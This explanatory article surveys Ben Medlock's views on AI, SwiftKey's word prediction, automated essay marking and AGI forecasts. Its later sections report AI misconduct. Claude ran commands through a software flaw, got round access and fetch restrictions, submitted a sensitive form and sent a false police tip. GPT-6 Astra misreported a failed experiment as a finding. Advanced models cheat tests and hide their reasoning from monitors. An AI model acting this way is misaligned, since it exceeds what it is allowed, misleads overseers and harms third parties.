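# Ben Medlock's interviews and talks on the limits and future of artificial intelligence

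## Who Ben Medlock is and what survives of his public statements

Ben Medlock is a British computer scientist who co-founded SwiftKey, which made a phone keyboard that predicts the user's next word. Between 2011 and 2017 he gave interviews, spoke at technology conferences and wrote a few pieces for the press. When he discussed artificial intelligence (AI), he said that software able to learn from data would soon be part of most of daily life, but that a machine with general, human-level intelligence was a long way off. By the end of 2014 he was arguing that general intelligence was distant because a truly intelligent machine would need something like a body. He made that the subject of a March 2017 essay for the online magazine Aeon, "The body is the missing link for truly intelligent machines".

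These views got attention in large part because of Stephen Hawking. SwiftKey had helped rebuild the software the physicist used to write and speak, and when Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that AI could end the human race, the BBC asked Medlock for a reply.

### From a Cambridge thesis to Microsoft

Medlock studied computer science for eight years, at Durham and then at Cambridge, according to *Life On The Pledge*, a question-and-answer piece from Founders Pledge, which helps company founders give money away. His doctorate was in natural language processing, the study of how to get computers to handle human language. He submitted his thesis in September 2007, and Cambridge's Computer Laboratory published it as a technical report, *Investigating classification for natural language processing tasks*, in June 2008.

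Classification means sorting items into categories. In the thesis's terms, a mechanical "learner" works out a mapping from a space of samples to a set of target classes. For junk email, the samples are messages and the classes are "spam" and "not spam". Someone labels a few thousand messages by hand, and the program looks for what distinguishes the two classes. The result is a function that assigns one of the two labels to a new message.

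Medlock tried this on four tasks. In topic classification, which sorts texts by subject, he studied how accuracy changes with the fineness of the categories. For spam, he assembled a new collection of emails and built a filter from language models, which assign each word a probability based on the words before it. In the standard version of such a filter, one model is trained on spam and another on ordinary mail, and a message is assigned to whichever class has the larger product of P(class) and P(words | class). The third task, anonymisation, means disguising references to real people, places and organisations. What counts as sensitive is partly a matter of opinion, so he made the system interactive and used active learning, in which the program chooses which examples a person should label next. The fourth, hedge classification, means finding speculative sentences in scientific papers, so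 that software collecting facts from the papers does not record a guess as a finding. The BBC later described his doctorate as being about how software can understand nuance in language, which probably fits hedge classification best.

Medlock carried the language models over into SwiftKey, the business he started in 2008 with Jon Reynolds, another Cambridge graduate. A £15,000 grant from Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, let them give up their day jobs, according to UKRI's *SwiftKey saves mobile phone users 100,000 years of typing time*. A second award, of £50,000, helped them build a prototype, according to a government news story, *Keyboard app developer Swiftkey bought by Microsoft* (2016).

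They also needed text to train on. Some of it came from iLexIR, a company co-founded by the Cambridge researcher Ted Briscoe, whose team worked on language modelling and classification. The University of Cambridge's *Text prediction technology saves 100,000 years in mobile phone typing time* quotes Medlock as saying that the data "made a huge difference at a critical early stage". (That page dates the start-up to 2009, but the founders' own account fits 2008.) The keyboard came out for Android phones in July 2010, and about 100,000 people downloaded it in the first week. A version for Apple's phones could not come out until September 2014, when Apple first allowed outside keyboards.

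During the same period, SwiftKey's engineers trained a personal language model on Hawking's published and unpublished writing, and Intel built it into his communication system. The company estimated that it doubled his typing speed. UKRI dates the invitation to 2014, but Medlock was in a better position to know, and soon after Hawking's warning he wrote that the work had already taken nearly three years.

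Microsoft announced in February 2016 that it was buying SwiftKey, whose software by then ran on more than 300 million devices. The deal closed on 1 March (Microsoft, 2016), at a reported price of $250 million. Medlock explained the decision on stage in London that September, and VentureBeat's *SwiftKey founder on selling his startup to Microsoft* quotes him at length. The founders had not been looking for a buyer when the talks began, but they came to think that a larger company would give them a better chance to try new ideas. Medlock felt they had done "pretty much everything we could do as a tech startup in London".

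Since the sale he has held advisory and executive roles at large technology companies and in biotechnology and clean energy. In 2025 he returned to Cambridge to join that year's cohort of the university's Better Futures Programme, with a project on the roots of social problems such as inequality. The programme's *Ben Medlock* lists the social impact of AI as one part of the project. Reynolds joined the same cohort.

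### Machine learning, narrow AI and full AI

Medlock's plainest account of his field is a 2014 column in the newspaper City A.M., *Meet the magical computing that puts the human into artificial intelligence*. He wrote that programmers have traditionally turned an expert's knowledge into logical rules, which the computer follows in a predictable way. But no one can write the rules for some tasks. His example is translation, where any list of instructions for turning English sentences into French ones would be unmanageably long and would still fail on ordinary text. In machine learning, the programmer instead builds a framework that can adjust itself and feeds it sentences that people have already translated. The framework learns from those examples how to translate new sentences, so the expertise comes from the data.

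Machine learning is a way of building software, while narrow AI and full AI, the other two terms Medlock relied on, describe how much the finished software can do. He used both in *Artificial intelligence how afraid should we be*, a guest column he wrote for the technology news site VentureBeat after Hawking's warning. Narrow AI solves one specific kind of problem. Medlock's examples were translation, the self-driving cars then on trial, Hawking's communication system and his own keyboard. A narrow system can still be better than any human at its one task. Watson, an IBM computer mentioned in the column, beat two human contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not drive a car.

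Hawking and Medlock both used the phrase "full AI", and Medlock's column uses it in two senses. In one place he describes it as AI that "could outsmart and consistently outpace human development", which is more than matching a person's intelligence. Elsewhere the standard is whether a machine could reproduce the intelligence of the human brain. A forecast about one need not hold for the other. "Full AI" is best taken to cover both, as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in general and not just at a given task. Most people now call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

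### The record, from 2011 to 2017

Four texts give Medlock's words at full length: the City A.M. column, the VentureBeat column, the Aeon essay and the transcript of an American radio interview. A BBC report from December 2014 adds several direct quotations. Much of the rest is recorded only in notices, which have a list of topics and perhaps a video, but no transcript. These notices can establish that he talked about AI on a certain day, but not what he thought.

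The earliest dated item is a talk Medlock gave in December 2011 at MEX, a conference on mobile product design. MEX describes the theme as making digital experiences feel more natural, and says he drew on his doctorate and on the making of SwiftKey. The summary does not discuss the limits of AI. An undated video interview about typing, BBC's *Mobile typing*, is probably from the same early period, because its blurb gives SwiftKey's downloads as just over six million.

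The next item is a short video for Techonomy, an American media and events company. According to Techonomy's notice, *SwiftKey CTO Debuts Our “Three Questions” Video Series*, Medlock talks about his company, the growing importance of AI and how technology is changing the world. The notice is also undated, but it puts SwiftKey's software on about 150 million phones, compared with more than 200 million devices in the 2014 City A.M. column, and mentions a recent funding round that SwiftKey announced in September 2013. It probably dates from late 2013 or early 2014.

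The City A.M. column can be dated to 2014 more confidently, since it refers to Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind "earlier this year". Although it is an article, it belongs with the talks because its last lines advertise Medlock's appearance at the RE.WORK Technology Summit in London on 18 and 19 September. No transcript of that appearance has turned up, and the column is the closest substitute, though he may have said something else on the day. Medlock writes in the column that he built a system for marking essays as part of his PhD, but the abstract of his thesis, *Investigating classification for natural language processing tasks*, does not include essay marking among the four tasks. He may have done that work during his doctoral years and left it out of the thesis.

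That autumn he also sat on a panel at *Wired* magazine's WIRED2014 conference with Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google. At Web Summit, a technology conference in Dublin, he recorded a video interview, which Tech.eu published on 19 December 2014 as *SwiftKey founder Ben Medlock on how AI tech can make typing 'fun'*. The accompanying text lists the subjects (the AI behind the keyboard, running a company of more than 160 people from London, and plans for 2015) and includes an apology for the background noise.

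Then came Hawking's warning. A podcast notice, Audioboom's *Could Artificial Intelligence signal the end of the human race?* (2014), carries the date 2 December, so Hawking spoke on that day or shortly before it. Medlock's response reached the public in three forms within a short time:

- The BBC interviewed him for an online article, BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*. The article quotes him directly in several places and paraphrases him in others, and the full interview is not in it.
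- On 5 December he was a guest on a BBC technology programme, together with Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University and the musician will.i.am. The notice for BBC's *Tech Tent 47* (2014) names the guests and does not report their answers.
- He wrote the VentureBeat column.

The column is the second piece of journalism that belongs with the interviews, because it covers the same ground as the BBC article at greater length. Both describe AI's history as one of over-optimism, with Alan Turing as the example. Both also compare the debate to earlier ones about atomic power and nanotechnology, and discuss the self-driving car that must choose between the people inside it and the people outside. In the column, Medlock also says outright that an intelligent machine would need a complex body, and he uses the research term for this idea, "embodied cognition". The closest the BBC article comes is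 a paraphrase saying that the environment forms the human brain. Someone who had read only the interview could easily miss that Medlock had expressed this idea before the Aeon essay.

In September 2015 Medlock appeared at another RE.WORK event, the Deep Learning Summit in London. A journalist interviewed him there and wrote about it in The Next Web's *SwiftKey’s new app could one day write entire emails for you* (2015). The article's only paraphrase of his views is that he eventually wanted the technology to write a whole email reply, which was then a long way off.

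He returned to the same summit a year later, on 22 or 23 September 2016, for a conversation with the writer Sally Davies. RE•WORK (2016) posted a video of it in October and lists its topics as including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The video would be useful because the conversation took place only six months before the Aeon essay. VentureBeat's reporter was in the room, but the published quotations are all about the sale to Microsoft.

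The Aeon essay followed in March 2017. On 25 December 2017, the American public broadcaster NPR aired an interview in which the host, Robert Siegel, asked Medlock how a phone guesses the next word. KCUR's *A Look At How Word Prediction Software Works* (2017) is the only verbatim transcript found of any of his spoken interviews. It is short and mostly about the keyboard.

Little turned up from after that, and his last known public statement on what AI can and can't do is nine years old. Mind Matters' *SwiftKey Co-founder* (2020) is about his views on AI, but someone else wrote it, and it is not evidence that he had said anything new. The Founders Pledge piece is in his own words and must date from 2025 or later, because he refers in it to the world after the cuts to American foreign aid, but its subject is charity and tax. General searches on his name found no statement about large language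 models, the much bigger descendants of his keyboard's prediction engine that now drive chatbots and AI agents. He may well have made one in a podcast or on stage.

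## Predicting words and understanding them

SwiftKey's keyboard corrected people's typing and guessed their next word. Medlock explained how the guessing works in his 2017 NPR interview, which KCUR published as a transcript. Large language models also learn by guessing the next word. The method is relevant to whether software that handles language well has to understand it, a question Medlock had raised three years earlier.

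### How a keyboard guesses

The simplest method is to count the words a person has typed and always suggest the three most common. Medlock said this gets about 10% of words right. It works that often because people repeat the same words, but the suggestions are the same for every sentence.

The program predicts better if it counts only what the person has typed after the same words before. In Medlock's example, "I love" might bring up "you" and "chocolates". But people often phrase things in ways they haven't before, and then their own history is little help, so the keyboard combines it with statistics from many other people.

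An invented example shows what the blending does. Suppose someone has typed "I love" 20 times, and a sample of other people's messages contains the phrase 10,000 times. One simple way to combine the two is:

P(word) = λ·P(user) + (1 − λ)·P(population)

P(user) is the share of this person's 20 uses in which the word came next, and P(population) is the same share for everyone else. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the personal history counts. The formula is only an illustration and not SwiftKey's own. With λ = 0.5, some of the candidates come out like this:

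| Next word | User's count (of 20) | P(user) | Others' count (of 10,000) | P(population) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 12 | 0.60 | 3,000 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| chocolates | 6 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.151 |
| this | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| running | 2 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.051 |

If no other word scores higher, the keyboard offers "you", "chocolates" and "this". On personal history alone, the third suggestion would have been "running". "This" replaces it even though the person has never typed "I love this", and "chocolates" stays because of the person's own habits. λ would have to be 0 for someone who had never typed "I love", so a practical system would raise λ as the history grows.

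By late 2017, Medlock said, the software could predict about a third of English words before the user had typed any of the word. Four or five years earlier the figure had been just under a quarter, and he hoped to get to 50% some day. His account of the method was probably simplified for radio. The notice for a SwiftKey talk in October 2015, the University of Oxford's *Doing practical language AI on a global scale and impact* (2015), already promises a tour of deep learning methods, which use neural networks with many layers. (It names no speaker.)

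The program can guess the right word even though the table above contains no information about what words like "love" and "chocolate" refer to.

### The essay marker

In a 2014 column for City A.M., Medlock asked whether this kind of ignorance matters. His example was a program he had built to mark essays. If someone can show mathematically that the program is as reliable as an examiner, he asked, does it matter that it doesn't understand the essays as a human would? He put "understand" in quotation marks and left the question open.

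Briscoe, Medlock and Andersen (2010) published results for what is very likely the same system. *Automated assessment of ESOL free text examinations* describes a program for marking the written part of the First Certificate in English, an exam for learners of the language. In his column, Medlock assigns the system to his PhD, but at least this version probably came later, since the report lists him under the company iLexIR and a Cambridge exam board paid for part of the work.

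The program turns each exam script into a long list of numbers. These record which words, word pairs and grammatical constructions occur, how long the script is, and roughly how many errors it contains. To estimate the errors, the program checks short sequences of words against a huge sample of English from the web and counts the ones that never appear there, since those are probably mistakes. The keyboard does something similar.

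The program then learns a weight for each number, and w stands for the full list of weights. Training uses pairs of scripts that examiners have already marked. The aim is for the weighted total, w·x, to come out higher for the better script in as many pairs as possible:

w·(x of the better script − x of the worse script) ≥ a fixed margin

A new script's total, rescaled to the exam's range of marks, is its mark.

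The data came from about 3,000 scripts written between 1997 and 2004. Four senior examiners also re-marked 100 scripts from 2001, so that the researchers could see how well human markers agree. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks rise and fall exactly together and 0 when there is no such relationship. The machine's average correlation with the other markers was 0.76, slightly below the four examiners' averages, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. The examiners weren't very consistent either. One script in a random sample of ten got 5 marks from the machine and 12, 5, 12 and 17 from the examiners.

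That is close enough to an examiner's reliability to make Medlock's question serious. But Briscoe and colleagues also warned that a good correlation is fairly easy to get. A 1966 system achieved one using superficial measures, such as the lengths of the essay, its words and its sentences, which students can easily manipulate once they know about them. The report calls such measures "proxies" for understanding.

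A year later the Cambridge group tested how easily a similar automated marker could go wrong. In *A New Dataset and Method for Automatically Grading ESOL Texts*, Yannakoudakis, Briscoe and Medlock (2011) took six high-scoring scripts, damaged each in five ways, and had an examiner mark the results. The correlation between the machine's marks and the examiner's was 0.96 when they scrambled the words within each sentence, but only 0.08 when they shuffled only the order of the sentences. The examiner gave the scripts with shuffled sentences very low marks, but the machine gave them high ones because it did not measure whether one sentence followed from another.

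### What Medlock's question was about

People might mean any of three things when they say a program handles language well. The program may be reliable at one task, such as marking scripts from a particular exam. It may be reliable at many tasks, including ones its makers never prepared it for. Or it may understand a text as a person does, with some grasp of what the words refer to. Medlock's question about the essay marker was whether reliability at one task is enough when the program doesn't understand the text as a person does.

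The results suggest that the machine's numerical measures are nearly enough for ordinary scripts from honest candidates. They were not enough for the shuffled essays, because the machine was reliable only on texts like the ones it had learned from. But the shuffled essays don't show that fixing this requires human understanding. Yannakoudakis and colleagues proposed adding another numerical measure, of how well the sentences fit together.

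The 2010 report, which carries Medlock's name, calls the complaint that a computer can never recognise creativity a "philosophical objection" and predicts that such complaints will fade as programs improve. It compares this with chess, where few people still say that computers can't play properly, though some deny that playing well is a sign of real intelligence.

This may seem to conflict with the 2017 Aeon essay in which Medlock argued that intelligence is more than using symbols to describe the world. He wrote that people know the world only as it appears to them, and that this is "rooted in our evolved, embodied needs as an organism" (quoted in the blog post *Is the body the missing link for truly intelligent machines?*, 2017). In the same essay, also on Big Think, he said that his work on language software mostly reminded him that "we're nowhere near achieving human-like AI".

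The two positions are compatible, because someone can believe that human understanding depends on a body and also that marking exams doesn't require human understanding. The positions would conflict only if Medlock had said that reliable performance is all there is to understanding. The column comes close to this claim, but says only that machine learning can challenge common definitions of understanding.

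Reliability across many tasks is more of a problem for Medlock's argument. If a program without a body could do most of what people do with language, it would be less clear why it needed the understanding it lacked. No such program existed when he wrote the column or the essay.

### From the keyboard to large language models

Like the keyboard, a large language model first learns to predict the next word. During training, it receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable, by lowering the average of −log P(next token | the tokens before it). To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

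One difference is scale. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, has 116.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Pre-Training*, an explainer on a personal blog, puts the training text of a leading 2026 model at 10 to 20 trillion tokens.

The architecture matters as much. A table of counts treats "I love" and "I adore" as unrelated, so its counts for one phrase don't help predict what follows the other. It also can't use much of the preceding text, because almost any long sequence of words is new. gpt-oss-120b is a transformer, a kind of neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. At each step it calculates how much weight to give the earlier tokens, so a name from several pages back can affect the next word.

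A model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever it receives, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers people prefer. According to *Pre-Training*, these stages use only millions or tens of millions of tokens and affect the model's behavior more than its capabilities. That probably understates their role today, since developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

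Learning to predict words can lead to more than a better keyboard, largely because predicting some text well requires doing the task it contains. Simple counts work well for guessing the next word after "I love". But a good guess after "The French for 'the dog is asleep' is" requires a translation, and one at the end of a worked calculation requires the result. A model that gets better at predicting all kinds of text therefore has to get better at many of the tasks that people carry out in text. In his column, Medlock treats translation and essay marking as jobs for separate systems, each with its own training examples. One large language model can now do both, along with many other tasks.

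### The beauty of language

At the end of the NPR interview, the host asked Medlock whether he was more impressed by how predictable people's writing is or by how individual it is. Medlock said that his technology depended on predictable, "functional" language, where people only want to get a message across and would rather not think about the wording. He contrasted this with creative language, and said that no technology could "come anywhere near capturing the beauty of language".

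That was a fair description of a phone keyboard in 2017. An experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, can serve as a test of whether the remark holds for newer systems. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and had them imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage's content.

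In a second version of the test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each. The 28 writers and 516 college graduates without special training then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments.

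The paper reports odds ratios, in which anything above 1 favours the AI. These are easy to misread. The trained writers' ratio of 1.87 for the quality of fine-tuned AI sounds like a preference of nearly two to one, but it means that they chose the AI passage 58% of the time. Converted in the same way, the results are:

| How often readers chose the AI passage | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
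|---|---|---|
| Better written: trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written: general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style: trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style: general readers | 51% | 80% |

With instructions alone, the AI lost badly among the people who knew most about writing, but fine-tuning reversed that result. Part of the reason seems to be that the fine-tuned models used fewer clichés. A detection program that had flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages flagged only 3% of the new ones. The general readers' judgments of quality deserve less weight because those readers hardly agreed with one another.

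On this evidence, Medlock's remark no longer holds for short passages. If trained writers slightly prefer an AI's prose to that of their peers, the technology has come close. The models tested are also old by late-2026 standards. But people decided what each passage would say, and the style came from the authors' own books. The experiment tested prose quality, so it can't show that an AI would find something worth writing about or keep a novel coherent.

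Complete short stories are a somewhat broader test. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 people rate human and AI stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. In the study's preprint, *Bot or not*, readers who had to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a story did no better than chance. In a separate part of the study, other readers rated a story higher when the researchers told them that a person had written it.

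Other results favour humans. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of short passages from recent novels. Two of them judged each of the 386 pairs, and the readers preferred the human version in 522 of the 772 comparisons, although they couldn't reliably tell which was which.

AI models also have a weakness that shows up only across many stories, so comparing one text with another misses it. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews research in which AI models kept returning to the same plot elements, while human writers rarely came up with each other's plots. Some of this sameness may come from the later stages of training, which *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found make a model's stories more predictable. A keyboard relies on predictable language, but predictability is usually a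 fault in fiction, and Medlock's distinction between functional and creative language still identifies something that AI models do less well than people.

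## Narrow AI, full AI and the charge of over-optimism

When Stephen Hawking warned about AI in December 2014, Medlock replied that full AI was a long way off and that researchers had a history of expecting it too soon.

### Hawking's warning

Stephen Hawking gave his warning about AI after a BBC journalist asked him about the communication system he was launching, which SwiftKey had worked on. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he calls the basic AI of the time very useful, but says that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

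Hawking feared a machine that could match or surpass people, not the new typing software that prompted his remarks. He said such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that humans, who change only through slow biological evolution, couldn't compete and would be replaced. According to The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, he and other leading scientists had already written a warning about AI for that newspaper in May.

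The BBC also spoke to Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter agreed that the necessary computing power and algorithms were a long way off, but he expected full AI within the next few decades. He thought people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time".

### Medlock's reply

Medlock welcomed the warning. He told the BBC that people in his field had a responsibility to think about all the consequences of their work, good and bad. In his VentureBeat column, he wrote that an open debate was overdue and that AI differed enough from atomic power and nanotechnology to need its own debate.

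Medlock doubted predictions about when full AI would arrive. He said Turing had expected truly intelligent computers by the end of the 20th century. Medlock thought people kept making this mistake because they underestimated the complexity of nature and of the human mind. Machines could imitate human intelligence in narrow areas such as translation, but a mind deals with a much wider range of problems and combines many more kinds of information. He also thought an intelligent machine would need something like a body. He therefore advised the BBC's readers to take talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt", and wrote in the column that the danger to mankind was "at the very least a long way off".

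He gave no date and no probability.

This reply doesn't contradict Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. In the BBC's report, Hawking doesn't say when full AI might arrive, and Medlock never says in the column that it would be safe.

Medlock also had hopes for AI more general than his keyboard. He wrote that software might play a central part in solving climate change or curing cancer if it could gather data from many sources and build complex concepts from that data. He thought this, too, would probably take a long time.

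### What past mistakes can show

Turing's forecast was more specific than Medlock's summary of it. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would be able to convince an average questioner that it was a person at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Medlock presumably had this broader prediction in mind.

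Medlock's column also lists a computer passing the Turing test among AI's recent achievements. He was probably referring to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced 33% of the judges at a London event in June 2014 that it was human. By that measure, Turing's forecast came true about 14 years late. But a charge of over-optimism depends a good deal on which of a person's predictions one picks. Turing was nearly right about the test but badly wrong about what passing it would mean, because hardly anyone thought the chatbot was intelligent.

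Even if the early forecasts were all wrong, it isn't obvious how much that should lower anyone's expectations for later decades. A standard formula for things that have never yet happened, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough idea. Treat each year from 1950 to 2014 as one failed attempt at full AI, which makes 64 failures, and assume no other knowledge. The chance of at least one success in the next n years is then:

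P = n / (n + 65)

For the 12 years from 2014 to 2026, the formula gives 12/77, or about 16%. The chance doesn't reach 50% until 2079. Judged only by the record of failure, full AI by 2026 was unlikely, but a 16% chance is high when the possible outcome is the end of the human race.

The calculation is crude, mainly because it treats every year alike. Medlock wrote that in the previous five years or so, machine learning and the growing supply of data had made software more reliable at problems that computers had long failed to solve. If the methods were improving that quickly, the failures of the 1960s and 1970s were a poor basis for predicting progress in the 2020s.

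### Whether a machine must be as complex as a mind

Medlock's point about complexity is strongest if full AI means a copy of the human brain's intelligence. Anyone who tries to build that will miss their deadlines if they underestimate the brain's complexity. But Hawking was worried about a machine that outperforms people, and such a machine needn't work the way people do. Medlock's own keyboard predicted words from statistics about what people had typed, which is surely not how a person decides what to write next.

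Large language models are a stronger example of this. Their developers didn't have to understand the mind, or even grammar, well enough to write it down. They wrote a training procedure that is simple compared with the models it produces, and the models learned the detail from text. Underestimating the mind's complexity turned out to matter less than Medlock expected, at least for work that people do with language.

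The complexity of the world is harder to avoid. However it works inside, a machine that takes over someone's job has to cope with everything the job involves, including the parts nobody thought to describe. Tests of AI on real work show that Medlock's argument still has some force on this point.

### From single tasks to most tasks

Medlock was right when he wrote that AI's successes were narrow, because each system he listed did one thing. That description no longer fits the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises a calendar, does research, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can use a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

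AI has also far surpassed most people in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems, as Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Excellence at one subject doesn't make a system general, and Medlock could have classed a machine that only proved theorems as narrow AI, like Watson. That classification is harder to apply to a version of a model that also writes code and answers letters.

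Whether such models count as full AI depends on the definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a fairly modest definition of AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, which involve more than using a computer. By this standard, he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He describes it as "jagged" because it performs at an expert's level in many tasks but falls well short of people in parts of others. Such a system fits neither of Medlock's two categories, because it isn't narrow but can't yet do everything a person can.

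The best evidence for Medlock's view comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and marks them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers the October round, in which a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the models are two-thirds of the way to matching an employee, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

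In general, the models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

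Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

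These results support what Medlock said in 2014, because 12 years later the best public models still couldn't reliably do the work of one small research organisation. They give much less support to anyone who says in late 2026 that full AI is a long way off. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand over his own job to AI. It failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

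### How long is a long way?

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who sat on the WIRED2014 panel with Medlock, now expects AGI in two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a higher bar than Mollick's. If he is right, AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, about 15 years after Medlock's column.

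That would not necessarily make Medlock wrong, since he could say that 15 years is a long time in computing. A reader in 2014 would probably have taken "a long way off" to mean at least several decades, but the phrase doesn't commit him to that. Because his forecast has no date, it is hard to prove wrong and of little use to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare.

Medlock wasn't unusually cautious for the time, either. No transcript of the WIRED2014 panel has turned up, so it's unclear whether he and Hassabis disagreed there. But Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) includes a prediction, apparently by DeepMind's founders, that solving the remaining technical problems will take "a generation of talented researchers". That estimate is close to Carpenter's "next few decades" and compatible with everything Medlock said.

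Medlock and DeepMind's scientists both spoke at the Deep Learning Summit in London in September 2016. According to a summary of Scott Carey's Techworld article by RE•WORK, the event's organiser, the scientists were working on progressive neural networks, which reuse what they learned on earlier tasks when they take on a new one. The aim was a more general AI, which was "still some distance away". The summary includes no comments from Medlock about general AI.

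If Hassabis's new estimate is about right, the people building general AI in 2015 overestimated how long it would take, the opposite of Turing's mistake. His estimate could be another case of over-optimism, and he runs a company that has much to gain from belief in rapid progress. But he had a similar interest in 2015, when DeepMind's forecast was much longer, so the models' progress since then explains the change better than self-interest does.

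### Harm without full AI

Medlock thought AI could do harm even before full AI arrived. In the week of Hawking's warning, the British government announced three trials of driverless cars, and Medlock told the BBC that they raised an ethical problem. The law had dealt with cars that had human drivers, but a driverless car is an autonomous agent and might have to choose whose life to protect. In his column he also mentioned data security, since machines would analyse more and more of people's lives.

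In the BBC's article, Alex Leveringhaus, a moral philosopher and lead author on an Oxford paper about robotic weapons, described a weapon that could fly into an area, look for targets and attack them without anyone pressing a button. Such a weapon would need only narrow AI, so it could kill people even if it were very bad at other tasks, such as translation.

In the driverless car problem, people have to decide what they want the machine to do. Some of the trouble in 2026 has been of another kind, in which an AI system does something its makers didn't want. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of case:

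- Claude exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, a version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

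People worry more about the unreleased models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, the models had become very hard to contain or control. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests and so can also reward it for cheating. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning.

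The sources are mostly anonymous, and they disagree about how serious the problem is. Some think researchers can fix it, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios, which published the report, that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Most important for Medlock's argument, developers are struggling to control their internal models even though, according to Mills, these models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

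None of these incidents comes close to the extinction that Medlock said was a long way off. But his reassurance rested on the distance to full AI, and Hawking's scenario could begin before full AI exists. To redesign itself faster and faster, a machine has to be very good at AI research, but it could still be bad at other tasks, such as drawing clear charts. Full AI could follow soon afterwards, because a system that keeps improving itself could work on its own weaknesses. In that case, the distance to full AI in 2014 would have been a poor measure of how much warning people would get.

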